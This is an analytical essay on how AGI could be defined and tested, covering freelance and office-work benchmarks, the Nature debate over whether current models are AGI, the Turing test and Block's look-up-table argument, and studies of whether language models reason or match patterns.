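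Better harnesses account for some of the rise since 2025, when agents could spend at most $30 on each project. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, three quarters of the median freelancer's fee.

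The center also tried to replace the human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI judge to match people's overall pass rate on older AI models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which is the kind of task that is difficult for AI agents.

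### Why GDPval gives higher scores

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human's without knowing which is which. At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists GPT-5.2's best result on that benchmark as 2.5%.

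The two tests involve different kinds of work. Most GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or slides, which suit a system trained mainly on text. The Remote Labor Index has much more video, 3D modelling, graphic design and audio. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check such work and correct their mistakes. For example, an agent that can't tell how its animation looks won't notice that a character's arm is detached.

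GDPval's tasks are also smaller, averaging about seven hours of professional work. But length probably explains little of the gap, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on freelance projects that had taken people longer. The gap may be due more to what GDPval's tasks leave out. Mazeika and colleagues consider GDPval a measure of how much AI can help professionals with parts of their jobs, and designed their own index to show whether AI can deliver a finished project.

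Newer models also score higher on office tasks than on freelance projects. Anthropic's results include AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work that scores answers against a rubric, or list of requirements:

| Model | AA-Briefcase | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 20.8% |

Opus 5.5 comes within five points of Fable 5.2 on the office test but completes only about half as many freelance projects. A model can score well on a rubric by meeting most of a client's requirements, but one serious flaw can make a finished product unacceptable.

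### What would satisfy the charter

Showing that a system meets OpenAI's definition would require listing the paid work that people do, deciding whether to weight it by hours or by pay, and finding that the system outperforms people at more than half of it with little supervision. Nobody has done this. The Remote Labor Index could serve as the test if its 240 projects were accepted as the list. A system would then have to outperform people on at least 121 projects. Fable 5.2 completed 99, or 41.3%, but the index also counts work that only matches a professional's, so Fable 5.2's score under OpenAI's definition could be well below that.

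The larger gap is in work that nobody can do remotely. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. A system that outperformed people at all of those jobs but no others would fall short of "most" by either measure, though only narrowly by wages. If Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% held for all remote work, it would cover work that earns about 19% of all wages. This estimate is rough because the index leaves out dealing with clients, which would probably lower the rate, and routine writing, which would probably raise it.

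Even if the charter's definition covered only work at a computer, whether a system qualified would still depend on the test. If matching a professional counts as success, GPT-5.2 passed on GDPval in December 2025, but at that time it could complete only one freelance project in 40.

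## The views that AGI is already here, or that the term should be dropped

Some researchers think the first version of ChatGPT was already AGI because it would attempt so many kinds of task, such as writing a poem, translating a text or answering a question about tax, even though many of its answers were poor. It multiplied badly, for example, while a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, but the calculator can do only arithmetic. Other researchers think the argument over what counts as AGI has become so confused that the field should drop the term.

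### Range without skill

Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which, as Krakauer recounts, could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that language models were already general in five ways. The models could discuss any topic people had written about online, do many kinds of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. They could also learn a task from the prompt alone. The essay's example is "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters. A model that has never seen the word can use that definition to produce "give" and "take".

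Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, see this as a break with earlier AI, because language models did tasks that nobody had planned for, while a narrow system may do several tasks but only ones its engineers had in mind. They compare these models to ENIAC, the slow and unreliable machine of 1945 that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Later computers were much better, but ENIAC was already general because people could program it with loops and conditional instructions.

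The comparison with ENIAC is imperfect because ENIAC's faults did not limit its range in principle. With enough time and memory, it could have carried out any calculation that a modern computer can, but a 2023 language model that failed at a hard proof would usually have failed however long it ran. Range and skill are therefore hard to separate completely, since a field is hardly within a system's range if the system gets nearly everything in it wrong.

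Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a standard of skill, saying the models performed "competently" at almost any information task that people can do, provided someone can put it into words and measure the result. Morris and colleagues rated the same generation of models only "Emerging AGI", so the two groups disagreed more about the models' skill than about their generality. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of "goal-post shifting".

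Agüera y Arcas had not changed his mind by September 2026, when he told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that people now confuse generality with superhuman ability, which is a separate dimension. He thinks language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much wider abilities, because predicting the next word takes knowledge of the world. Musser points out that other abilities can survive without language in people, who can lose their speech to brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

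### The dispute in *Nature*

In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current models have human-level intelligence. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can.

Chen and his co-authors use three levels of evidence, which Erika Johnson of their university describes in an article. The lowest is ordinary conversation. Other researchers at the university had found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. The next level is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his co-authors say that the best models have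 reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third.

They answer objections by asking whether we would hold the same failing against a person. They argue that a model's inventions do not disqualify it, because people have false memories, and that an inability to move does not disqualify it, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Critics also object that models need far more examples than a child does. They reply, in a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took one year. This is true, but it answers the objection only if intelligence is skill. Chollet would say that the player who needed one year had shown more intelligence, so the example will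 persuade only people who already reject his definition.

Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that the comment defines AGI by what humans can do, yet calls it a bias to expect a machine to move and handle objects as humans do. Chen and his co-authors could fix this by limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues did.

*Nature* later published replies. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that the comment mistakes high test scores for flexibility. It cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. A test that compared only the final ratings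 would miss this difference, which matters to anyone relying on the answers.

Their account of the term's history is less convincing. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence, and that defining it by economically useful work came later. That fits Goertzel and Pennachin's book, but Gubrud's 1997 paper had already defined AGI partly by its ability to replace people in industrial and military operations. They also play down AI's proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which may have stayed open because they were obscure. Obscurity would not explain why the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, stayed open. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof, which it said an unreleased model had generated and Astra had formalized and verified. The AGI Society noted that month that the proof was still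 subject to independent scrutiny.

In *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models by their behaviour. He argues that we do not fully understand how the brain produces intelligent behaviour, but we know that language models work by predicting tokens. In his view, that mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so their behaviour is no reason to suppose they are intelligent. He would accept AGI only if a system did something its known mechanism could not fully explain. By this standard, the better engineers understood a machine, the harder it would be for it to qualify, even if its abilities stayed the same.

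### The claims about Astra

Greg Brockman's claim for GPT-6 Astra was more tentative than the headlines suggested. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he told journalists that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise, but AGI had turned out to be "almost this blurry thing". He cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and considers it a detail whether it does so by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself.

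Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, a research organisation, observed that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. These include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test, Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, and the coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In the Lovelace test, a system must create something that its designers cannot explain by how they designed it.

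The comparison is inconclusive. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. On newer tests, Astra's results vary widely, from 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, to 57.2%, even with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems. OpenAI says the model that generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was more capable than Astra. Even if the proof is correct, it is therefore better evidence about OpenAI's research than about the product Huang was praising.

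Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thinks it lacks a creative spark. By contrast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that Astra would be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "very AGI-like". Creativity is a high bar for a definition based on ordinary human ability, since plenty of people never invent anything important.

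Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much today's systems consume. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would be much more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. His view is close to Chollet's but stricter, because ARC Prize requires only that a system learn as efficiently as people do. The computer scientist Toby Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such an example would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but not Agüera y Arcas's claim that it is general.

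### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how far the verdict depends on the definition. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. No particular person made the claim in those words. Aguilera Briones composed it from arguments common between 2023 and 2025, then checked it against five families of definition:

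| What the definition measures | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Models beat educated adults on many tasks | AGI, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of workers | No evidence of broad replacement | Undecided |
| Position on a scale of levels | Morris and colleagues' rating of "Emerging" | Not yet |
| Full range of human abilities | Severe gaps, especially in long-term memory | No |
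| Efficiency of learning | Best 2025 contest entry solved 24% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | No |

The claim that AGI is already here could be established only under the performance-based definition. The phrase "well-educated adult" helps to obscure this because it is used for two different standards. The models meet the easier one, which requires them only to outperform the adult on a chosen set of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to match the adult on every ability, which the models of 2025 could not do. Someone who hears the claim may wrongly assume that a system has met this harder standard.

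These verdicts are based on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did the scoring, and acknowledges that others might score it differently. The result for learning is the most dated, given Astra's later success on ARC-AGI-3. But even with newer models, the performance-based definition still has the weakness that whoever makes the claim can also choose the tasks.

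### Proposals for a better term

Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless outside its technical use in the study of human test scores. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested "artificial capable intelligence" instead, with a test in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig doubt that making money is a good measure of capability.

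The most detailed proposal, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and one co-author, 2026), argues that no intelligence is general, including ours. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and we mistake this for generality because we can't see what we are missing. For example, an ordinary computer can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, who seems brilliant only because other people are so bad at chess.

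Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected to this argument when LeCun made it in 2025. They said a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data, just as a simple computer can in principle run any program. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both statements can be true. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, suspects that people discussing general intelligence often confuse human intelligence with the idea of a universal computer. A universal computer can imitate any other, but may do so too slowly for anyone to call the result intelligent.

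Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system would qualify if it could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure a system by how quickly it learns. Their definition is close to Chollet's, but it drops human performance as the benchmark and the word "general" from the name.

It is also harder to satisfy than most definitions of AGI, because the system has to surpass people at everything they do. Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be possible to assess, and that OpenAI's fails because its list of tasks is endless. Theirs has a similar problem, because they do not say which tasks are useful, how many a tester should try or how fast is fast enough.

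### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem (1997). They take it to mean that no single method works best for every problem, so truly general intelligence is impossible. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) states the version for learning more exactly: every learning method has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible problems.

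For example, suppose a learner knows whether it rained on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict Wednesday. If 1 means rain and 0 means a dry day, the eight possible records run from 000 to 111. A learner that always expects Wednesday to be like Tuesday is right for four of them (000, 011, 100 and 111), and one that always expects a change is right for the other four. No rule can do better, because each combination of Monday and Tuesday weather is followed by rain in one record and by dry weather in another.

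The tie depends on giving all eight records equal weight. In a town where the weather stays the same from one day to the next 70% of the time, the learner that predicts no change is right 70% of the time, and the one that predicts a change is right 30% of the time. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't show which learner will do better in that town.

The tasks people care about all take place in one world, where objects persist, causes have regular effects and the same laws of physics apply everywhere. A learner that exploits these regularities can outperform other learners on a huge variety of tasks. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out such a learner. Even Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight instead of taking a uniform average.

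Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument that if a system divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This would be decisive if every task needed its own training. But someone who has learned to read can use the skill for both law and cookery, and doesn't have to prepare for jobs that never come up.

The argument for specialized systems is still a good one. AlphaFold predicts protein structures so well because its designers concentrated on that problem, and a system that also had to do laundry would probably do worse with the same resources. But a system can be general without being the best at anything, as most people are. It can also use specialized systems, as today's language models already do when they call other programs to make up for their weaknesses.

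### General at which tasks?

Angshul Majumdar makes the more modest argument that "this system is AGI" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. The frequencies alone can change the verdict. Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of coding tasks and 20% of video-editing tasks, and the pass mark is 80%. If nine tasks in ten are coding, it succeeds at 87.5% of tasks overall (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20%) and passes. If the two kinds are equally common, it succeeds at 57.5% and fails.

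Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, but his proof does not show this, because it requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If a system fails at 1% of tasks under a definition that allows 5%, replacing one task in a hundred with something it can't do would raise its failure rate only to about 2%. A critic would have to replace just over 4% of the tasks to push the rate above 5%.

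AGI is still a meaningful term when it is defined relative to a specified set of tasks. In 2019, for example, Chollet limited his definition to tasks that people can learn. Easwaran thinks people are clearly more general than thermostats or calculators, but that some systems are so different from us that neither they nor we count as more general. A language model that can draft a contract in Finnish but can't remember yesterday's conversation may be one of them.

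Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a practical objection in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), where they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its effects on the world were immediate. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would not help businesses and governments decide what to do next, because AI affects the economy only as people find uses for it and reorganise their work, which takes years. The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was an exception, but it was no longer in effect when Huang made his announcement.

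But a change can matter without happening at a particular moment. Day is different from night even though nobody can name the minute when one becomes the other. Chen and his co-authors admit in *Nature* that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but say that "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". A person is a clear case of general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly isn't.

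This is a good answer to anyone who would drop the term only because its boundary is vague, but it does not help when people are measuring different things. Two people who disagree about whether dusk is day or night are still both judging by the amount of light. Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, judges a system by the range of tasks it will attempt, and Bach by how much text it must be trained on first. They could agree on every fact about Astra, and on where to draw the line for each measure, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

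## Should a definition look at how a system works, or only at what it does?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains why philosophers disagree about machine intelligence by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. People can fake a cold by coughing and staying in bed, because a real cold also involves an infection. Speaking perfect Italian for an hour can't be a way of faking fluency, because speaking like that is fluency. If intelligence is like fluency, a definition of AGI need only mention what a system does. If it is like a cold, a system could behave perfectly and still not be intelligent, so a tester would also have to examine how it works.

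### Turing's case for judging by behaviour

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, and that answering it by looking at how people use the word "think" would amount to an opinion poll. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed a game instead. A man and a woman, both out of sight, answer an interrogator's typed questions, and the man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In today's standard version, a person and a machine both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell which is which.

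Turing's main argument was that we already judge one another by behaviour. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so we follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He also expected questioning to expose a machine that had only memorised its answers, as an oral exam does with a student. In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

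Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary. He argued that a person pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow arithmetic, and that a machine might fail the test because it thinks in a way unlike ours.

### What happened when a model passed

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the standard version with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was human. An AI system that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games. These are the results from 1,023 games:

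| System | Instructions | Games in which interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Detailed persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Detailed persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21% |

The persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't claim to know much about the world. With it, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. In later studies, GPT-5 also passed, according to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), and a model passed in Finnish, according to *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026). *Who are you?* (2026) points out that 70% correct identifications after five minutes, which people sometimes treat as Turing's pass mark, was his prediction for machines around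 the year 2000. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time.

Few researchers now regard the Turing test as a measure of AGI, and these results help explain why. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making it better at reasoning. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA, which matches key words to stock replies, to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Turing had expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. A system that knows much more than people therefore has to hide it to pass.

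Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, not intelligence directly. They add that tricks of style can't fully explain the results, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person. This is fair, but seeming human through a few minutes of chat takes much less than learning a job. Even Chen and co-authors, in *Nature*, treat conversation as the lowest level of evidence.

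These faults lie mostly in how people used the test. A better interrogator could spend the five minutes teaching both witnesses a new card game and seeing how they played. To show that judging by behaviour is itself a mistake, a critic needs an example of a machine that would satisfy even the best interrogator without being intelligent.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up its replies. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Suppose a vast team of programmers lists every opening remark an interrogator could type and writes a sensible reply to each. They then do the same for every remark that could follow, until the table covers a full hour of conversation. The machine finds the conversation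 so far in the table and types the stored reply. It has a sensible answer to anything the interrogator types, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. Both opponents face brilliant play, but once we learn his method we stop giving him credit for it, although none of the moves have changed.

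The example shows that no amount of sensible behaviour logically guarantees intelligence, because at least one way of producing that behaviour involves no intelligence. Block still accepts that an intelligent system could work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have a very different psychology, and says that only chauvinism would make us call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one mechanism, so it gives little support to a definition of AGI that requires a particular design.

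Block says it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the table, because he is arguing about the concept of intelligence and the machine only has to be conceivable. The objection is about the table's size. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, an estimate Block considers, a conversation of 100 such sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

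Shieber, a computer scientist, accepts that answer but asks what a tester could conclude about machines that can exist. He generously assumes that the universe stores one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across and calculates, rounding up, that it could hold at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so after about 670 bits the universe could not store them all. English carries roughly five bits per word, so the limit comes after fewer than 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. His later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), also allows for the time communication takes. This reduces the limit to a few seconds, according to his blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

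A tester can try only a tiny sample of the possible conversations, and a table could cover that sample by luck. Shieber compares the questions to darts thrown at random at a board. If 75% of the darts land on red, probably about 75% of the board is red, and more darts make this more certain. If a system could handle no more than half of all possible tests, the chance that it would respond sensibly in at least 75% of *k* randomly chosen tests would be less than e^(−*k*/16). That limit is about one in 500 for 100 tests and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

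The same reasoning applies to other tasks. A table of the products of all pairs of two-digit numbers has 8,100 entries and fits easily on a computer. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, too many to store, so a system that correctly multiplies randomly chosen pairs must be calculating.

Good behaviour over enough unfamiliar cases is therefore strong evidence of something better than a table. But the calculation assumes that the tester draws cases at random from the whole range, and a benchmark whose questions resemble the practice material samples only a small part of it. A system can also fall short of intelligence without being a pure table. Block suggested a hybrid with a smaller store of replies and some tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, not to have proved that passing the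 test is enough. For language models, shortcuts are a more realistic worry than a complete table, and testers can expose them by choosing cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Two meanings of System 2

In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished what a system does from how it does it. He described three levels of explanation, using a cash register as an example. At the first level, the register does addition, which is the right operation for combining prices. At the second, it follows a particular procedure, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying the one. At the third, gears or circuits carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may use the same procedure on very different hardware, while another machine may add in binary and get the same totals. Burnell and colleagues cite Marr when they explain why their ten faculties describe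 only what a system can accomplish.

"System 2" can name something at either of the first two levels. As a kind of performance, it means getting unfamiliar problems right when they take several steps, which is what Bengio's tests of new combinations look for. As a mechanism, it means working through those steps one at a time in working memory, as in Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 processing. In people the two usually go together, so psychologists seldom have to say which they mean. In machines they can come apart:

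| System | System 2 as performance | System 2 as mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Solves unfamiliar problems by writing steps and relying on them | Yes | Yes |
| Solves them in a single pass, with no intermediate steps | Yes | No |
| Writes steps and relies on them, but solves only familiar problems | No | Yes |

A reasoning model might belong in the first row for algebra and the third for an unusual kind of puzzle. The verdict also depends on which mechanism the definition requires. LeCun's Mode 2 has to predict the result of each action and search for the best sequence of actions. A model that solved every new problem by writing out steps, but never made such predictions, would meet Evans and Stanovich's standard for System 2 but not LeCun's.

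AGI is better defined by performance than by mechanism. Psychologists still dispute which mechanism people use, so we couldn't apply a definition that required the same one until they agreed. Such a definition would also exclude the system in the second row for solving new problems too quickly, which would be an odd reason to deny that a machine is general. But mechanism still matters as evidence. Engineers inspect a bridge's design because they can't test the bridge under every load, and knowing how a model reaches its answers can likewise help predict how it will do on problems nobody has tried. If a model's answers don't depend on its written steps, those steps are a poor reason to expect success on other problems, though the model's past successes still count.

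### Judging by how the ability was learned

Block suggested that his machine lacked a "richness" of processing that might have to do with learning and with applying general principles to problems, but he did not develop the idea. A tester could measure part of this richness using a definition based on learning efficiency, such as Chollet's, which does not require a particular mechanism but depends on more than a system's final score.

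Such a definition explains what is wrong with the look-up table without checking for a particular internal design. The programmers supplied every answer, so the table's performance comes entirely from prior knowledge rather than experience. A person who copied out the whole table would not have learned to converse either.

A short test of learning would still not expose the table. In some of its hour-long conversations, the interrogator explains a new card game and then plays it, and the stored replies would include a few early mistakes followed by steady improvement. An observer would think the machine had learned quickly, and could discover otherwise only by knowing what it contained before the conversation started. Shieber's calculation rules out such a table in practice, but the same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with a language model trained on many similar games. So unlike a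 definition based on performance, which can be applied by testing the system alone, a definition based on learning requires evidence about the system's history.

### The model or the whole system

All of these definitions also need to specify what counts as the system. The narrowest choice is the trained network alone. A wider one adds the harness, which provides memory, search tools and the ability to run code.

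The main reason to judge the bare model is that a harness can contain other people's intelligence. A programmer who writes a maze-solving routine for one game has done some of the thinking, as did the people who wrote Block's table. Block also mentions a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because a person is at the other end. A system that passed its hardest questions to a human expert would do well on almost any test, but nobody would count the expert's ability as the system's. Web search is a less extreme case. Burnell and colleagues note that if a system looks up the date of a battle, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory for history.

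Those on the other side argue that results for a bare model predict a product's behavior less and less well, because people use the product with its tools attached. They add that the human brain also consists of connected parts with different functions, and we don't test one part and call the result the person's intelligence. An employer has even less reason to separate the parts, since the finished work is the same whichever part produced it. The narrowest boundary also makes some questions meaningless. A single pass through the network produces one token, so if a tester doesn't count the loop that feeds each token back in, no reasoning model can write a chain of thought.

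The usual comparison is with a person using a calculator. We don't say that the calculator makes her more intelligent, but we let her use one at work, and she still has to know which numbers to multiply. She should be allowed to use it in a test of whether she can do the accounts, but not in a test of mental arithmetic. When we compare people and machines, both should have the same tools, as Burnell and colleagues say.

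The comparison fits some parts of a harness better than others. A calculator adds an ability that people don't have in their heads, but a store that keeps a model's reasoning from one move to the next gives the model something people already have. Removing that store is more like making a person forget her plan after every move. Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3, from the harness that kept its reasoning, is therefore the fairer one to compare with the scores of people, who played with their memories intact. The comparison would be unfair if the harness also included hints about the games.

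A definition of AGI should therefore cover the whole system, provided that its developers fix the harness before they see the tasks, use the same one for every task, and allow no live human help. General tools such as a calculator or a notebook then count as part of the system, but a routine written for one game does not, because somebody would have to write another for the next unfamiliar game.

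## Do current models reason, or do they match patterns?

A model matches patterns when it answers a question by its resemblance to examples in the training data, and it reasons when it applies a rule that also holds for unfamiliar cases. Either method can produce the right answer to a familiar question, so researchers try to tell them apart by changing a problem's surface details, such as names and numbers, while keeping its logic the same.

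Suppose the training data included the problem "Ana has 12 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?" with its answer, 7. In a new version, Ben has 47 pencils. A model that reasons will subtract 5 from 47. New names should not affect its answer, larger numbers should cause only an occasional slip, and it should ignore irrelevant information. A model that matches patterns should do worse the more a question differs from familiar ones, and its mistakes should often be the right answers to the familiar version. A lower score on large numbers fits either hypothesis, because they are both harder to calculate with and rarer in training data.

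### Templates for school arithmetic

The best-known test of this kind came from Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started with 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that developers may have trained on. They turned each question into a template with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in the blanks in 50 different ways to make 5,000 questions. They also lengthened some questions and added irrelevant clauses to others. They tested 25 models, which saw eight worked examples before each question and wrote out their steps. Here are the percentages that four of the models got right:

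| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 81 | 38 | 18 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 42 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 95 | 88 | 63 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 93 | 94 | 77 |

Most models scored a few points lower when questions used new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. Extra conditions lowered them further. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. In the longer versions, the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24, and bills over $10 then get a 25% discount, which brings it to $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps rose, as they would expect from pattern matching. But a discount that applies only above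 a threshold is also a harder kind of step, and the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, hardly declined.

The irrelevant clauses produced the most striking failures. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. A pattern matcher would make this mistake if similar clauses in its training data usually called for subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

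### The statistical objections

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that some of the variation was due to chance. If a model has a probability *p* of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a variance of 100*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.8, the variance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4, so scores from 72 to 88 are unremarkable. The 12-point gap between Gemma 2 9B's best and worst sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found noteworthy, is narrower than that range.

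They also noticed that the templates made the arithmetic harder. One original question involved 62 toys, but its template allowed only numbers between 100 and 500. Using a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of that question's calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall, although it comes from a single template.

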